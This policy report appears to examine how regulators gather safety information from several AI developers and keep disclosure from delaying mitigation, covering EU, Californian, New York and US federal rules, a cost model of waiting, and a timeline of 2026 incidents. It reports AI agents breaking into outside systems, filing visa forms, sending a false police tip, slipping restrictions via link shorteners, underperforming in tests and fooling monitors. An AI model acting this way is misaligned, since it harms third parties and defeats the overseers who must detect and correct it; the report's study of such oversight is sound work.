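# How regulators gather safety information from several AI developers, and how to keep disclosure from delaying mitigation

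## What the regulator needs to know, and where delay can enter

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff train the models, test them with the help of contractors, and use them internally, sometimes well before any customer sees them. Governments take an interest because the models could harm people far outside these companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon, one that enables catastrophic cyberattacks and one that evades human control. A regulator, meaning any public body that oversees such models, can observe very little of this directly and learns about the dangers mostly from the companies it oversees.

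A developer that hands over its evidence promptly lets the regulator find a danger early and choose the right mitigation (any step that reduces the danger, such as a fix, a restriction on use, a pause or a withdrawal). But evidence also raises questions that take time to answer. A report may lead to a request for more data, and the data to a new test, while the danger continues. So the regulator has to get the facts from several developers without letting the fact-finding delay mitigation.

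### What developers know

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. They keep much of this information private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers. For a regulator investigating a danger, the most useful information is about test results, incidents, safeguards and how the developer uses its own models.

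Test results matter because nobody can reliably predict which models will have dangerous abilities, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed, and an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tests for it. Incidents include near misses that never make the news and stay in the developer's files. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm from systems already in use but tracked no near misses.

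A description of a safeguard, such as a monitoring system, does not show whether it works. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should disclose whether they have tried to make a model fool its monitors. They cite a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

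Internal use of a model is the hardest for a regulator to observe. When a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used inside the company produces no such signals. It also often runs with fewer restrictions than the public version, and it can change from week to week without a release date that would prompt a fresh assessment. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem here, because a regulator needs some information before it can know what information to demand.

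Developers have reasons for withholding information, and some of them are good. Kolt and colleagues list trade secrets, reputational damage, legal liability and the fear of being the only firm to disclose. Details of safeguards could also help an attacker get past them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can address most of these concerns by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators in private. They concede that no secure channel removes the risk that the regulator will read the details and object to what the developer is doing, though regulators want the details so they can make that judgment.

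### Why one developer's evidence is not enough

Two developers can have the same problem without knowing it. In late July 2026 Irregular, a contractor that tests the hacking skills of AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed all the breaches to one issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with seven weeks between the first disclosure and the last. Each disclosure on its own looked like one company's accident, and the common cause showed up only when somebody compared them.

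Models may also share flaws that no contractor introduced. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random picking among the three wrong options. The more accurate the two models, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

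Results in forecasting are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. By a standard formula, *n* equally noisy forecasters whose errors correlate at *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

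These studies measured wrong answers, so their figures should not be applied directly to dangerous behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that separately built models may share vulnerabilities. Even that possibility gives a regulator reason to question other developers straight away when a flaw is confirmed at one. It also means that clean results from four developers may provide little more assurance than a clean result from one, particularly if all four used the same kind of test.

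### Five stages from danger to mitigation

Suppose a common training method leaves models from several developers with a tendency to look for ways around access controls when something blocks a task. The response to the first breach has five stages: detection, reporting, an information request, further investigation and mitigation.

The detection lag is the time between an event and someone at the developer noticing it. It can be long even when nobody is hiding anything, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) produce far more records than people can read. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had noted the break-in by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review that covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*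 (2026).

Developers partly choose how hard they look for safety problems. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A rival's disclosure can instead prompt a developer to look harder. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the software company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

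The developer then has to submit an incident report, which notifies a regulator that its system caused, or nearly caused, a specified kind of harm. The reporting lag is the time between learning of the event and giving that notice. Engineers want to finish their analysis first, lawyers want to check the wording, and everyone wants to avoid bad publicity. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the agency that ran the portal at least 29 days after learning of the event. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Governments add further delay. The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after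 OpenAI sent it.

An information request is a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers. When several developers are involved, the slowest one tends to determine how long the process takes. If each of four developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of replying within a month, the chance that all four do so is 41 per cent. The replies may not be comparable, since each developer runs its own tests and keeps records differently. Some will be incomplete, whether accidentally or deliberately, and the regulator may have too few staff who can recognise this.

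Further investigation is the stage with no natural end. Investigators want to reproduce the behaviour, find its cause and learn how often it would occur in ordinary use, but the science is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": test scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere, so a test that finds no problem may mean little. A reasonable person could therefore ask for one more study after almost any finding. Meanwhile, developers release new models, and somebody has to check whether the old findings still hold.

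Mitigation, the last stage, still takes work after a case is settled. Developers have to build a fix and check that it does not break something else. Customers who rely on the model oppose restrictions. A developer that withdraws its model when others do not may lose business to rivals whose models have the same flaw, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to act first.

### Honest delay and strategic delay

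Some of this delay is honest, because the developer has not yet noticed the problem or does not know how serious it is. Delay is strategic when the developer postpones mitigation for its own benefit by choosing what to disclose, when to disclose it or what to investigate next. A developer can do this without lying. For example, it can submit accurate documents and propose a scientifically respectable study that it picked because the study takes a year.

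From outside, a careful firm can look much like an evasive one. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the contractor had declined to tell him whether the flaw affected any clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was still going on, which either kind of firm would say. According to Irregular's later account, it had already told Google by then, so it knew of at least one other case when it declined to answer, though a duty of confidence to a client could also explain its silence.

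Developers also have a respectable security reason to wait, because publishing a weakness before its owner has repaired it could help attackers. OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026). Security could justify a delay in telling the public, but it is a poor reason to delay telling the owner, who cannot repair a weakness without knowing about it. OpenAI apologises for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), but the apology does not establish whether the delay was deliberate or the result of confusion.

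To tell them apart, an outsider would need information that the developer holds: when staff first suspected a problem, which tests they considered and dropped, and who decided the order of work. Motives within a company are also mixed. An engineer who asks for another month may be sincerely unsure, while the manager who grants it may be thinking about a product launch. A regulator has a better chance of working out who gains from a delay, which requires only rough figures for cost and harm.

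### How long waiting is worth it

Suppose a suspected flaw has a 0.5 probability of being real. If it is real, it does $10 million of harm a month until the developers mitigate it. Mitigation costs them $40 million, whether or not the flaw is real. A test lasting *T* months would show whether it is.

Acting now costs 40 for certain. Waiting costs nothing in the half of cases where the test clears the model. In the other half, society suffers the harm for *T* months and then the developers pay the 40 anyway. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

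0.5 × (10*T* + 40) = 5*T* + 20.

This is less than 40 only if *T* is under 4 months. Waiting has an even chance of avoiding a pointless mitigation, which is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20, but it adds 5 a month in expected harm, which cancels that benefit after four months.

Now suppose a developer bears the whole 40 but only a fifth of the harm. The fifth is invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a share well below one is realistic. The developer's expected cost of waiting is then 0.5 × (2*T* + 40) = *T* + 20, which is below 40 for any test shorter than 20 months.

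| Length of test | Cost of waiting to society | Cost of waiting to the developer | Who prefers to wait (acting now costs 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 30 | 22 | Both |
| 6 months | 50 | 26 | Developer only |
| 12 months | 80 | 32 | Developer only |
| 24 months | 140 | 44 | Neither |

The developer's interests conflict with society's when the test lasts between 4 and 20 months. A 12-month test, for example, leaves the developer better off by 8 and society worse off by 40. Their interests agree on tests shorter than 4 months, so a request for a two-month test gives the regulator no reason to suspect the developer.

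Both limits depend on the probability *p* that the flaw is real. If *h* is the monthly harm and *C* the cost of mitigation, society should wait only for tests shorter than (1 − *p*)*C* / (*ph*) months. The developer's limit is that figure divided by its share of the harm. Evidence that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts society's limit from 4 months to 1, and the developer's from 20 to 5. Evidence that lowers *p* to 0.2 extends society's limit to 16 months. A developer that can shift the regulator's estimate of *p* can therefore change how long the regulator is willing to wait.

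This result depends on three simplifying assumptions. First, future costs are not discounted, so a cost next year counts as much as a cost today. A developer that prefers to pay later has a further reason to wait. Second, mitigation ends the harm completely. If it ended only half the harm, each month of waiting would add half as much avoidable harm, and society's limit would double to 8 months. Third, the only options are full mitigation or none, with no cheap interim mitigation, a temporary measure that applies while the investigation continues.

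The assumption that most favors waiting is that the test is perfect. Suppose instead that a three-month test is inconclusive and *p* is still 0.5. The harm already done doesn't affect the next decision, so the regulator faces the original choice again: a loss of 40 from acting now, or an expected loss of 35 from waiting three months for another test that is supposed to settle the matter. Four such tests take a year, with an expected harm of 60, and the calculation favors waiting before each one.

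## How regulators collect safety information now

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report certain incidents promptly, often within a fixed number of days. EU law also lets the regulator demand documents and test a model itself. But none of these laws sets a deadline for the regulator to stop commissioning tests and decide. The US federal government has also told developers to report incidents, but as of December 2026 it has not finished building a system to receive the reports.

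### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more power over AI developers than the American laws do. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the developer, and heavier duties if the model poses "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the leading models passed some time ago. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. The main powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), are to request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines.

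Article 55 contains the duty to report. The developer of a model with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. National authorities must hear as well where appropriate. The article gives no number of days. For that, developers look to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that they can sign to demonstrate compliance. A signatory has

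- two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach,
- ten days for a death,
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Because updates follow, it can send the first report before finishing its analysis. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to a European Commission FAQ, but Meta declined to in 2025. Developers that have not signed need only report "without undue delay", so two developers with the same problem can face different deadlines.

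Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also ask it to request information the panel needs for its own work. The developer must supply what the Commission asks for, and is responsible for any gaps even if its lawyers send the reply.

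Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing, and a recital in SpringLex's copy of the Act (2024) gives the need for independent expertise as the reason.

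Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it, which could delay mitigation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it, without meeting that condition. But these steps are drastic, and a regulator will hesitate to take them on weak evidence. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

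Article 101 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for breaching its duties, failing to comply with an information request, giving misleading answers, denying access for an evaluation or disregarding a measure under Article 93. For a developer with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The reach of these powers is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain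 under human direction*. One could argue in response that an agent inside another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The courts have not yet settled the question, which matters because many of the incidents of 2026 began in tests.

Besides information from developers, the AI Office takes complaints from companies that build products on those developers' models, under a procedure described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Its staff is small for the work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

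### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries give the state some information about internal use, which outsiders cannot observe.

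The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Lastly, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

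An agent that breaks into a company's servers without injuring anyone will therefore usually fall outside the definition, unless it deceives its developer in the process. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand documents or test models, so the office depends heavily on what developers decide to report.

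New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but with a shorter reporting deadline. According to a compliance guide in the National Law Review, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The developer therefore cannot delay the report by putting off its own conclusion, but it may amend the report later. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies in New York.

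The reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register, and the department's current guidance has them file a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Attorney General, who announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Certain filing failures carry a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

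### Washington

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress, mostly through announcements. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. As far as press accounts show, it also cited no statute that would let the task force punish a developer for failing to disclose, so its effect depends on what else the government could do to a company that ignored it.

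The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. For now, developers know that they should report "immediately", but there is no settled definition of what to report, what form to use or who should receive the report.

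Three federal agencies partly filled this gap on 16 October with voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes its main definition, under which a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator has set, even if no outsider is harmed. The guidance also covers near misses, which makes it far broader than California's definition.

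The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A source in the article also expected the agency to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow such a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and defying that order would be contempt.

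The FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer law, such as misleading claims about safety. Such evidence may well reveal a danger that several developers share, but the inquiry is not meant to find one, and lawyers who expect a lawsuit tend to answer narrowly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the Force's four leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would expand incident reporting.

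| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Power to compel | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident report (Article 55 and Code) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Legal duty to report | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU information request (Article 91) | Commission wants to check compliance | Set in each request | Commission | Legal duty to answer | As above |
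| EU evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Set in each request for access | AI Office or its experts | Access to the model | As above |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Legal duty to report; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation, large developers |
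| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Legal duty to report; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident involving a developer's model | Immediately | Federal government; system unfinished | None stated | None stated |
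| FTC civil subpoena | Suspected breach of consumer law | Set in each demand | FTC | Court order | Contempt of court for defying the order |

### The Commission's requests, August to November 2026

In 2026, the EU used these channels when several developers had incidents at once. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. They said the companies would supply more information and the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

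The European Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, probably on Monday 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and had reason to know it as a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers that week, citing an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests the same day, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

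The spokesman said there were more than 30 recipients. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data. She gave these figures in TVN24's Polish report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Euractiv and Mondaq both reported more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures match the spokesman's total better.

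The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Along with the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, which could make the replies easier to compare.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about how binding it was. In EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without being fined, and has to reply only once the Commission issues a formal decision. The Mondaq article describes the same arrangement for some AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. But for general-purpose models, under Article 91, the developer "shall supply" the information. Euractiv describes a practice between these two. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission sends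 another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Nobody has tested whether companies must answer the safety questions, because all of them had replied by November.

Sources also disagree about whether the August requests already concerned the summer's incidents. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that article, the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents both companies had voluntarily handed over were insufficient. The headline of a 9 October agency report on cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, also linked the requests to the attacks.

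Virkkunen's own descriptions are more general. In August, and again in two speeches in October, she listed security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In her 9 October speech, she said the security questions covered whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. The incidents may well have prompted that question, but it concerns precautions rather than a particular break-in. The Commission therefore probably asked about safeguards in August and about the incidents themselves in November, when Virkkunen presented the questions about incidents as new. Without the wording of the August letters, one cannot rule out that some of them touched on incident reports, particularly as Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

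The Commission sent the second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists a few days later that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. She said that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have a complete picture. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

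The Commission asked these basic questions 108 days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It evidently did not learn from a report about a single incident how many others there were. This may be partly because developers were still discovering incidents during the autumn, and partly because of uncertainty over whether the Act covers tests at all.

The November questions, as Virkkunen described them, went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though she acknowledged that other companies had had incidents. Irregular's tests had led to break-ins by models from Google and Meta as well.

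The Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October for a special meeting on losses of control, according to the panel's page. In November the AI Office was still analysing the August replies. Asked what might come next, Virkkunen said that information requests are always the first step and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Her answer suggests that the Commission had not formally opened one, and that Euronews used "investigating" in a looser sense.

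### How long governments waited to hear

The table is a rough comparison, based on the public record, of six incidents or groups of incidents from 2026. It gives the date of the event, the date by which the developer knew, the date it told a public body and the date of publication. A dash means the available accounts give no date.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Told a public body | Published |
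|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July (European Commission) | 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September (the agency running the portal) | After 10 September |
| Anthropic: break-ins during evaluations | From April | Late July | By 30 July (European Commission) | 30 July |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October (State Department) | 9 October |
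| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October (the police) | By 9 October |
| Google: break-in during Irregular's test | May | By late July | – | Mid-September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered the announcement a day later. A public authority therefore heard about the attack from the victim before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

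Accounts differ on whether the Medicare break-in happened on 18 or 19 June, possibly because of the time difference between the United States and Australia. The April date for Anthropic's evaluations comes from a July report by Anadolu Agency, and the late-July date comes from the company's review of its test runs. Google's late-July date is the date of Irregular's notice, and the mid-September date is an estimate based on the seven-week spread of the four companies' announcements.

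In most of these cases, the developer took much longer to detect the incident than to report it. OpenAI took seven to nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its agents and at most one more day to tell the Commission. Anthropic took roughly three to four months to find the earliest of its evaluation break-ins, then told the Commission within about nine days. Its false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed from July until late September, and the police heard in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but nearly all of that delay came before detection.

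The Medicare case is the clearest exception, where reporting took at least 29 of the 84 days. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have cut the total to at most 58 days, and California's 15-day deadline would have cut it to at most 70. These figures are only illustrative, because the break-in probably fell outside the definition in California's law, and New York's law was not yet in force. The EU, California and New York rules also require developers to report to public authorities, not to the owner of the system that a model broke into. The Australian agency learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to email it. A report to regulators in the EU or California would have reached the agency only if an official there had passed it on.

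For the visa forms, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how long the company took to discover the applications and how long it then took to report them. The State Department heard more than four months after the first application and between five and ten weeks after the applications in August. Anthropic reported them within a day if it discovered them on 7 October, but waited for weeks if it discovered them in August. The guide in the National Law Review recommends keeping records of when a developer learned the relevant facts and when it decided whether to report them, which would show how long each step took.

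All the fixed deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. They can shorten the delay between discovery and reporting, but a developer that takes four months to find an incident and reports it the next day has met every deadline. The EU's information requests come closer to addressing slow detection, because they cover how developers monitor their models.

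## The view that regulators should gather evidence first and in cooperation

Some officials and researchers think a regulator should learn what it can from developers before it restricts them, and should get the information by agreement where possible. They expect rules written later to be better. Several of them also want some compulsory reporting, so they differ from other groups mainly over what a regulator should do first.

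### The case for learning first

A rule written early may rest on a wrong guess about where the danger lies. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) gives the example of FM radio in the United States in the 1930s. RCA, the established AM radio company, warned the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with AM stations and with the new technology of television. Nobody could test these warnings, but the regulator cited them when it placed heavy restrictions on FM. The public went without a better technology for well over a decade, and when FM reached the market, RCA captured the benefit. Such a rule is hard to undo because, while it is in force, nobody gains the experience that would show it is unnecessary.

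Supporters of cooperation also point out that developers understand their systems best, and the incidents of 2026 support this. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got around restrictions by using free link-shortening services, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). A regulator drafting rules for safe testing a few months earlier would probably not have thought of that. But RCA also knew more than its regulator, which made a mistake by believing it. Callander and Li accept that the best experts often work for the firms developing a technology, but warn that those firms care about their own profit rather than the effect on society.

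The remaining argument is that regulators learn more from candid conversation than from compulsion. A formal demand covers only what the regulator thought to ask for, and a cautious lawyer will provide nothing more. In conversation, an engineer can mention a worrying result that nobody asked about. Atkins (2026), chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* that "as innovation often begins in dialogue, so oversight strengthens through it." He was talking about the use of AI in finance, not about dangerous models, but the same reasoning applies.

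The events of the summer partly support this view. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their break-ins before they told the public, although this was not purely voluntary because the duty to report serious incidents already applied. The AI Office reportedly found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

### Who holds which part of it

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force. In an interview on 17 October, he called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and companies, so that officials stay informed but are "not holding people back" (MeriTalk, 2026). He worries about losing a race, and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

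Clayton favours dialogue about where the technology is going, but he is open to compulsion once something has gone wrong. In the October interview he also said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and he used Anthropic's visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory incident reports.

The companies' own version of the view is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement of 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to

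- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems,
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to see that problems are fixed,
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls,
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

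The accord has a large gap as a way of informing a regulator, because none of its four commitments has the company send the results to the government. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also lacks a common auditor and a single method of testing. A regulator that did obtain the audits might therefore be unable to compare them, as it would need to do to spot a flaw that several developers share.

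The signatories agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the end of January. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month to examine the safeguards before that review. The signatories also agreed in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

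The European Commission also starts with questions, but it does so because they are the mildest way to enforce the binding rules it already has. Developers that cooperate know that an evaluation or a fine may follow. Before August the Commission's supervision was "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. The Commission is now building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

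In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that evidence should shape policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Their position is therefore compatible with early legislation, as long as the early laws mainly serve to gather evidence, and it does not support leaving developers alone until the science is settled.

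### When it pays to let a system run

Some information appears only once an activity is under way. For example, nobody knew in advance how millions of people would use chatbots. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) work out when a regulator should allow an activity in order to learn about it. They focus on company mergers but also discuss new drugs, oil drilling and genetically modified crops.

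The model has two periods. At the start, nobody knows the activity's value to society, θ, which may be negative. If the regulator allows the activity and the firm goes ahead, society receives θ in the first period and everyone learns what θ is. The regulator then either lets the activity continue for a second period, worth *n*θ, or orders the firm to undo it at a cost of *k*. It should order this only if continuing would do more damage than undoing, that is, if θ is below −*k*/*n*. The expected value of allowing the activity is

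E[θ] + *n* × P(θ ≥ −*k*/*n*) × E[θ | θ ≥ −*k*/*n*] − *k* × P(θ < −*k*/*n*).

The terms are the expected result of the first period, the activity's value in the second period if it passes review, and the expected cost of undoing it.

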